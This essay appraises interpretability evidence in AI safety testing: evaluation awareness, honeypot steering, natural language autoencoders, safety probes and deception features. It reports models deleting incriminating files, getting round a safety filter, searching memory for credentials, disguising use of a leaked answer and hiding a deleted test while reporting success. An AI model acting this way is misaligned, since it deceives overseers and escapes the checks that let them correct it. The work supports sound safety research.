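In 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 took no misaligned actions, such as destroying evidence, in several of Anthropic's safety tests. But it often remarked that the situation looked like a test, which researchers call *evaluation awareness*. This makes the good results hard to interpret, because a model may act differently when it sees no sign of a test. Fortune (2025) reported that Apollo Research, an outside group that tested the model, could not rule out that this awareness partly explained the model's low rates of deception.

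Anthropic therefore tried to suppress the awareness and see what changed. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes 14 steering vectors that might represent it. Ten were dictionary features with labels such as "fake or suspicious content". The other four came from pairs of prompts, with one prompt in each pair calling a scenario fictional and the other calling it real. The researchers steered against each vector at every token and counted misaligned actions.

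The main test used 100 *honeypot* prompts, which are invented situations that give the model a motive and an opportunity to misbehave. In one, the model works for a company and has been sharing the company's secrets. A compliance scan is coming, but the model could delete the incriminating files during a maintenance window before the scan without leaving a record.

| Test | Model mentions a test, no steering | Misaligned, no steering | Misaligned, awareness suppressed |
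|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots (100 prompts) | Over 80% | 0% | 0% to 8–9%, depending on the vector |
| Research sabotage (50 prompts) | 100% | 0% | Up to a few percent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

As a control, the researchers steered against ten random dictionary features at the same strength. None of these produced a misaligned action on the honeypots, so disturbing the model in an arbitrary direction doesn't explain the increase. Anthropic concludes that the model's "propensity to avoid misaligned behavior is partially conditioned on evaluation awareness".

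The evidence supports this as a claim about rates on the honeypots. The model always chose its most likely next token, so luck in sampling doesn't explain a rise from 0 to 8 in 100. For other prompts of the same kind, the 95% interval around 8 in 100 is about 4–15%. That range is probably too high for a typical vector, because 8–9% was the highest of 14 results, and Anthropic had tuned the steering strength to get the largest visible effect without making the responses incoherent.

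The 8% misalignment rate depends on the steering vector, and several vectors gave 0%, so it cannot be treated as the model's true rate, previously hidden by test awareness. Steering may have removed only part of that awareness, which would make 8% too low, or damaged the model's judgement in other ways, which would make it too high. Claude Sonnet 4, the previous model, misbehaved on about 11% of the same prompts without any steering.

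In one transcript, the unsteered model refused to delete the incriminating files and didn't mention a test. When the researchers steered against a vector for "testing" as opposed to "conversation", it deleted them. This is good evidence that the vector changed the outcome on that prompt, but weaker evidence that the model had refused because it recognised a test. Anthropic suggests that steering may instead have pushed the model to take every available action without thinking about the ethics, or made it reason less well.

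The overall rate doesn't explain individual refusals either. Even the most effective vector left the model behaving well on about nine prompts in ten. Anthropic also checked whether the features predicted behaviour without steering, using 1,000 responses from an earlier version of the model. Among responses that didn't mention a test, the features distinguished aligned from misaligned ones only weakly, though better than chance.

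**Deployment.** The experiment gives little evidence of how often the model misbehaves with real users, because every prompt was invented. Anthropic says that even a perfect understanding of behaviour in contrived tests would probably not be enough for confidence about the real world.

A test can also cover less than its number of prompts suggests. In a passage quoted on Simon Willison's blog, Anthropic says it left out the full results of an older set of tests for Claude Haiku 4.5 because the set consisted of many similar variants of three scenarios, and the company did not trust it to represent real extreme situations. If the model always passes or fails all the variants of a scenario together, passing all three scenarios shows with 95% confidence only that it would misbehave in fewer than 63% of such scenarios.

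The result doesn't clearly extend to other Claude models. *Tim Hua's Shortform*, a series of online posts, points out that similar steering made Claude Opus 4.5 mention tests less often but had little effect on misalignment. Hua would be more confident that the model was no longer aware of being tested if it had stopped mentioning tests altogether. A commenter objects that steering could stop a model from talking about a test without stopping it from noticing one.

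Suppressing test awareness in an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, released in limited form in April 2026, made the model somewhat more willing to help with misuse but had limited effects on deception and power-seeking. Anthropic reports in the Claude Sonnet 5 system card that evaluation awareness has so far had "only modest behavioral effects".

### Transcripts selected for alarming activations

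The card for Claude Mythos Preview includes several striking episodes from training. Anthropic found them as follows:

1. Choose dictionary features for concepts such as deception, unsafe behaviour and distress.
2. Take a sample of training transcripts and record how strongly each feature fires at its peak in each one.
3. Flag a transcript if a peak is in the top 1% compared with a reference set.
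4. Have a Claude model sort the flagged transcripts into groups, and discard groups where a feature fired for a dull reason, such as fiction about the concept.
5. Pick out the groups with notable or concerning behaviour, and review the worst by hand.

In one episode, the model had to delete some files, but a bug had left it without the deletion tool, so it emptied them instead. While it was considering this workaround, a feature labelled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" fired.

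One such transcript is enough to show that the behaviour occurs, even without the feature, because anyone can read in it that the model emptied the files. The feature helped find this case among a great many others.

Flagging transcripts this way can't show how often a behavior such as deception occurs. If new transcripts resemble the reference set, each feature flags about 1% of them. In a set of 100,000 transcripts, a "deception" feature would flag about 1,000, whether the set contained 5 transcripts with deception or 500. The share of transcripts with at least one flag depends on how many features the researchers track. With 50 independent features, it would be about 39% (1 − 0.99⁵⁰).

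To estimate the rate of misconduct, researchers also have to review a random sample of the transcripts that the features didn't flag. Suppose 1% of transcripts are flagged and reviewers find misconduct in 30% of those, or 0.3% of all transcripts. They then read 300 random unflagged transcripts and find no misconduct. Up to about 1% of the unflagged transcripts could still contain it, so the overall rate could be anywhere from 0.3% to about 1.3%, with most of the uncertainty coming from the unflagged transcripts.

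Anthropic presents the episodes as case studies and as evidence that this kind of monitoring is useful, and both claims stand. Other statements in its cards sound more general. The Mythos Preview card says that when the model does something it shouldn't, features showing some awareness of this are "often" active. The card for its successor, Claude Mythos 5, goes further and says that the model sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions, and that Anthropic's analyses indicate it is "aware that these actions are transgressive while it engages in them".

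Such statements would be easier to judge if they reported how often the features fire during transgressive actions and how often they fire during similar but harmless ones. A feature for "unsafe and risky code" might be active during most security work, including legitimate work. Anthropic made this kind of comparison for emotion vectors and found that vectors for positive emotions, such as calm, were on average more active before destructive actions than before harmless steps in similar transcripts.

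A feature that fires during a misdeed may not have encouraged it. In one session, Mythos Preview searched a running program's memory for login credentials the model lacked. Anthropic restarted the session many times from the same point while steering with the "unsafe and risky code" feature. Turning the feature down made the model search less because it stuck to ordinary methods, and turning it up had the same effect because the model refused the task as unsafe.

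The episodes also come from early versions of the model, so even a well-measured rate from these transcripts would apply to versions Anthropic didn't release. Anthropic believes the destructive behaviour is much rarer in the final version.

### What a rate of unspoken test awareness measures

A model can recognise a test without mentioning it. To look for this, Anthropic's researchers used a method that puts activations into words. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe how it works. A *natural language autoencoder* (NLA) consists of two language models:

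- The *verbalizer* receives one activation h and writes a short text about it.
- The *reconstructor* receives only that text and tries to rebuild the activation. Its result is ĥ.

Training rewards the pair for making the error |h − ĥ|² small. The evaluated NLAs explained 60–80% of the variance in the activations.

*Natural Language Autoencoders* (Anthropic, 2026) drew attention because its results suggest that Claude Opus 4.6 recognises tests much more often than it says so. In a test of destructive coding, the paper reports signs of test awareness 16% of the time, although the model never mentioned being tested. It reports such signs on 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding benchmark, and in under 1% of real conversations on claude.ai.

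The unit of these figures is the transcript, and they depend on the rule for counting one. The researchers picked 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each transcript and had the verbalizer describe the activation at each token. A language model then judged whether each description showed test awareness, and the transcript was counted if at least one did.

A rate of 26% of problems is consistent with anywhere from 0.5% to 26% of readouts being positive. The share is 0.5% (0.26/50) if each flagged transcript had one positive description, and 26% if all 50 were positive. The published rate would also change if the researchers sampled 10 or 200 tokens per transcript instead of 50.

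The rule also magnifies the judge's mistakes. Two of the researchers checked 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the judge on 97% of them. If the remaining 3% were all false alarms and independent of each other, the rule would flag 78% of transcripts with no awareness (1 − 0.97⁵⁰). The rule flags under 1% of real conversations, so false alarms there must be far rarer than 3%. They could still be more common on test transcripts, which contain more exam-like text.

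Internal coding sessions gave a higher figure than claude.ai. The rule flagged 2 of 50 transcripts, both conversations about designing tests. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues treat this 4% as a rough level of background noise, but with only 50 transcripts, its 95% interval runs from about 1% to 13%.

On a test where the model could blackmail an engineer, the method erred in the other direction, finding less awareness than the model openly expressed. The model mentioned the test in only a small part of a long response, which a random sample of 50 tokens could easily miss. Even descriptions of tokens right beside the remark showed no awareness.

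Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say the measure isn't calibrated, so a result of 20% does not mean the model believes it is in a test 20% of the time. They recommend using it only to compare sets of transcripts, and they tested it for this use. When they steered the model towards or away from test awareness, the measured rate rose or fell as expected on all six tests they tried. When they rewrote the prompts of eleven tests to be more realistic, the rate never rose, although some of the falls were too small to distinguish from noise.

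A comparison can survive a good deal of error. Suppose the rule flags a share t of transcripts with awareness and a share f of those without, and that both are the same for tests and real use. Then

difference in flagged share = (t − f) × difference in true share.

Since t − f is at most 1, the true difference is at least as large as the measured one. On that assumption, awareness is at least 25 percentage points more common on SWE-bench Verified than in real conversations. The difference could be smaller if exam-like text causes more false alarms.

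### The same data, counted three ways

For Mythos Preview, Anthropic applied the verbalizer once per turn, at the token that opens the model's reply. The tests were simulated conversations in which another AI system tried to provoke bad behaviour. One investigation could branch into several conversations.

| What counts as one case | Share with test awareness |
|---|---|
| A turn in a test | 7.6%, mostly unspoken; another 9.4% unclear |
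| A conversation in a test | 28.7% (unspoken only) |
| A whole investigation | More than half |
| A turn in internal coding sessions | About 0.3% (unspoken only) |

Depending on the unit counted, the model shows signs of recognising the test in 8% of cases, 29% or most of them. Larger units give higher figures because they offer more chances to find at least one sign. Anthropic adds that some investigations end with an open discussion of the test, which may raise the highest figure.

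The fair comparison with real use is 7.6% against 0.3%, both per turn. The seven flagged turns came from 465 coding sessions, so at most 1.5% of sessions had one. But ordinary coding is low-stakes, and Anthropic notes that the model might wrongly suspect a test more often in real situations with higher stakes, where its behaviour matters most.

### How far to trust a single readout

A rate over many transcripts can be useful even if individual readouts are often wrong. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the verbalizer's descriptions make false claims about the text at a substantial rate, and that this rate stayed about the same throughout training. The verbalizer named a particular chronicle when describing a passage about Korean historical records, though the passage didn't mention it. Claims about the general theme were more often correct than claims about details, and a claim was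 more likely to be true if it appeared at several nearby tokens.

These checks cover only claims about the text, where a researcher can look up the answer, so they can't confirm that the model believed it was in a test. Good reconstruction can't confirm this either. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that a description can contain enough information to pick out the right activation and still be wrong about what that activation does. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) therefore judges each claim in a description separately instead of giving the whole description one score.

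Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that removing a true claim from a description harms the reconstruction more, on average, than removing a false one, but the pattern was too noisy to verify individual claims.

*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) tested NLAs for a small open model, Qwen3-8B, on questions with known answers. One task was to guess a writer's age group, native language or historical period. With nearly every wording of the question, the model answered more accurately from descriptions of four to eight activations than from the text. So a few descriptions together can bring out information that the model doesn't give when asked.

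The position and layer also affect what a readout shows. In models trained to keep a secret word, the descriptions mentioned the word far more often at the start of the model's reply than elsewhere. For some words, an NLA recovered the secret more reliably from an earlier layer than from the one the NLA was trained on. A single readout that doesn't mention a test is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't recognise one.

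Readouts are least helpful for telling whether a model would have acted differently if it hadn't suspected a test, which is what safety teams most want to know. Bazzani and Mossing cite an earlier study in which NLAs were no better than the transcript alone at predicting whether an edit to the prompt would change a model's behaviour. In their own experiments, extra training and better NLAs didn't improve results on the similar task of telling whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer.

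Different methods can also support different readings of the same transcript. In one session, a safety filter stopped Mythos Preview from adding a dangerous setting to a script, and the model planned a way round the filter. Features for evasion, secrecy and policy violations fired, but the verbalizer described the workaround as a legitimate solution. Anthropic suggests that the features reflected the act of getting round a check, and that the model didn't regard this as wrong. Someone who looked only at the features would probably have concluded that the model thought it was doing something wrong.

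Anthropic advises reading the descriptions for themes and confirming those themes with other methods. Used this way, the descriptions can produce good leads. In an exercise that tested only one model, which researchers had deliberately misaligned, an AI auditor had to find the model's hidden motive. Without access to the model's training data, the auditor succeeded in 12–15% of attempts with an NLA and in under 3% with other interpretability tools.

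### Recognising a harmful request and responding safely

Another argument for safety uses a measurement about requests to support a conclusion about responses. The argument is that if a model's activations clearly separate harmful requests from harmless ones, the model understands what it shouldn't do and can be expected to behave well.

Li, Yang and colleagues tested this step in *Latent Safety Probes* (November 2026). They used four open models with 7–12 billion parameters and collected harmful and harmless requests, some worded like benchmark prompts and others like casual conversation. They scored the same probes against two sets of labels, one for whether the request was harmful and one for whether safety judges (language models trained to rate safety) classified the response as unsafe.

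| What the score has to predict | Best probes, AUROC | Pool of safety judges, AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Is the request harmful? | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| Is the response unsafe? | 0.83 | 0.84 |

The probes were nearly perfect on requests and much weaker on responses. One of Li and colleagues' examples, from newer probes, shows why. A user asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for a graphic depiction of domestic violence, and it refused. A probe for harmful requests correctly gave a score of 0.998, and a separate probe for unsafe responses correctly gave 0.069.

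A score of 0.83 may sound fairly good for predicting behaviour, but a detector can get close to it without knowing anything about behaviour. Take 500 harmless requests and 500 harmful ones, and suppose the model answers 100 of the harmful ones unsafely and refuses the other 400. A detector gives every harmful request a score of 1 and every harmless one a score of 0. Each unsafe response then outranks the 500 responses to harmless requests and ties with the 400 refusals. Counting a tie as half, the AUROC is

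(500 + 0.5 × 400) / 900 ≈ 0.78.

The detector would have the same perfect score on requests whether the model refused all 500 harmful ones or complied with all of them. Its accuracy therefore can't show that the model is safe.

The figures in the table also have weaknesses. The researchers picked the best probes after seeing the results, some requests appeared in both the training and test data, and the numbering of the benchmark questions gave away part of the answer. In a follow-up, they corrected the last two problems and trained new probes directly on the safety of the responses. These probes read the activation at the last token of the prompt, before the model starts its response.

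On Llama, the new probe reached an AUROC of 0.983, with a 95% interval of 0.967–0.995. Its score of 0.973 on harmful requests alone is stronger evidence, because recognising that a request is harmful doesn't help there. On the other three models, the scores over all requests were 0.889, 0.899 and 0.938. Probes can therefore use activations to detect whether a response is likely to be unsafe, provided that researchers train and test them on responses.

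Those results are also limited in scope. The labels come from other language models, which could share mistakes. The probes for harmful requests reached an AUROC of 0.873–0.886 on data from an outside source, but the researchers haven't tested the probes that predict responses this way. In a separate scenario that changed the model's persona, response length alone gave an AUROC of 0.995 on Llama, so a high score can easily come from something other than safety.

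### When no deception feature fires

The most reassuring claim would be that a model isn't deceptive because no deception feature or probe fired. Anthropic's cards contain narrower versions of this argument.

One safety conclusion concerns a single moment, when Mythos Preview wrote a database search. The model had instructions not to look at records that contained the answer to its task. While fixing another problem, it wrote a search that was too broad, and the answer appeared in the results. It then used the answer and made its margin of error look "tight but not implausibly tight" to avoid suspicion. Anthropic reports that no concerning features were active when the model wrote the search, "suggesting that this was genuinely accidental".

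The features' earlier inactivity is stronger evidence here than inactivity usually is, because features for cheating and for having privileged information fired strongly once the answer appeared. The dictionary could evidently detect something of this kind in this setting. The same features might not have fired if the model had planned the leak, but the later activity does make an accident more likely.

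In another episode in the same card, Anthropic draws the opposite conclusion from a silent dictionary. The model broke an existing test while fixing some others, deleted it, and reported success without mentioning the deletion. On about 10% of the tokens, the verbalizer described concerns about grading, such as a worry about being "penalized for deleting tests". No dictionary feature for awareness of a grader fired. Anthropic suspects that its dictionary was too small to have learned one. (The instructions had mentioned rewards, so some of the descriptions may simply reflect the prompt. Anthropic also didn't test whether this awareness affected what the model did.)

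Both interpretations are reasonable, but only the first episode provided evidence that the relevant features could fire. Without such evidence, a reader can't tell whether the model lacked the thought or the feature for it was missing. DeLeeuw and colleagues' lying game showed that features with "deception" in their labels can stay inactive through most of a model's lies.

The Sonnet 4.5 card makes a similar inference about the whole model. During training, two features became less active on honeypot tests: one for harmful, mystical-sounding AI personas and one for attempts to bypass safeguards by describing misaligned AIs. Anthropic says this suggests a real improvement in alignment. That may be right, but the model also became more likely to treat the honeypots as tests over the same period. Responses that discuss a test instead of playing along might activate these features less, regardless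 of how the model would act in a real situation.

A silent detector can support a numerical claim if researchers know how much it misses. Suppose it catches a share s of deceptive responses, and it flags none of n random responses from real use. The 95% upper limit on the rate of deception is then about

3 / (n × s).

If a detector that catches 94% of deception flags none of 10,000 responses, the upper limit on the deception rate is about 0.03%. If it catches only 2%, the limit is 1.5%, which would allow 150 deceptive responses. Hollinsworth and colleagues' probe had both of those detection rates for the same lie, depending on which customers the model was talking to. If nobody has measured the detection rate s on the kind of deception in question, the absence of flags sets no limit on how often it occurs.

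Even a low limit would apply only to responses in that kind of use. The claim that a *model* isn't deceptive also covers situations that haven't arisen yet, including ones where it has more to gain. Anthropic does reach conclusions at this level, but in more guarded terms. Its risk report on Mythos Preview says that Anthropic does not believe the model has coherent dangerous goals, or that it can deceive well enough to invalidate the company's evidence. The report also says that the model is willing to take misaligned actions to complete a task.

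Such conclusions can change quickly. In the later card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low rather than very low", citing greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity tests. Those incidents are evidence from behaviour.

### Which claims hold up

The table lists the claims in order, from those that stand as they are to those that fall.

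| Claim | Unit measured | Unit claimed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suppressing some test-related vectors made Sonnet 4.5 misbehave more on honeypots | 100 prompts | The same kind of prompt | Stands |
| Mythos Preview sometimes worked around restrictions during training | Selected transcripts | Those transcripts | Stands |
| NLA readouts show test awareness more often in tests than in real use | Sets of transcripts | The difference between the sets | Stands, if false alarms are about equally common in both |
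| Activations reveal whether a request is harmful | Requests | Requests | Stands for the models tested |
| Opus 4.6 recognises a test on 26% of SWE-bench Verified problems | Transcripts, 50 readouts each | The model's beliefs | Narrowed: on 26% of problems, at least one readout suggested it |
| Mythos models are aware of their transgressions | Features in certain transcripts | The model's transgressions in general | Narrowed: features with relevant labels fired during some of them |
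| Activations predict unsafe behaviour | Responses, as rated by other models | A model's behaviour | Narrowed: true of probes trained on responses, in four small models |
| Mythos Preview saw the leaked answer by accident | Features at one moment | The model's intention | Narrowed: features that fired later were silent when it wrote the search |
| Sonnet 4.5's true misalignment rate is 8% | Steered responses to honeypots | The model in use | Falls |
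| The flagged transcripts show how often Mythos Preview misbehaves | The top 1% by activation | All transcripts | Falls |
| A model that recognises harmful requests behaves safely | Requests | Responses | Falls |
| No deception feature fired, so the model isn't deceptive | Certain features on certain texts | The model | Falls |
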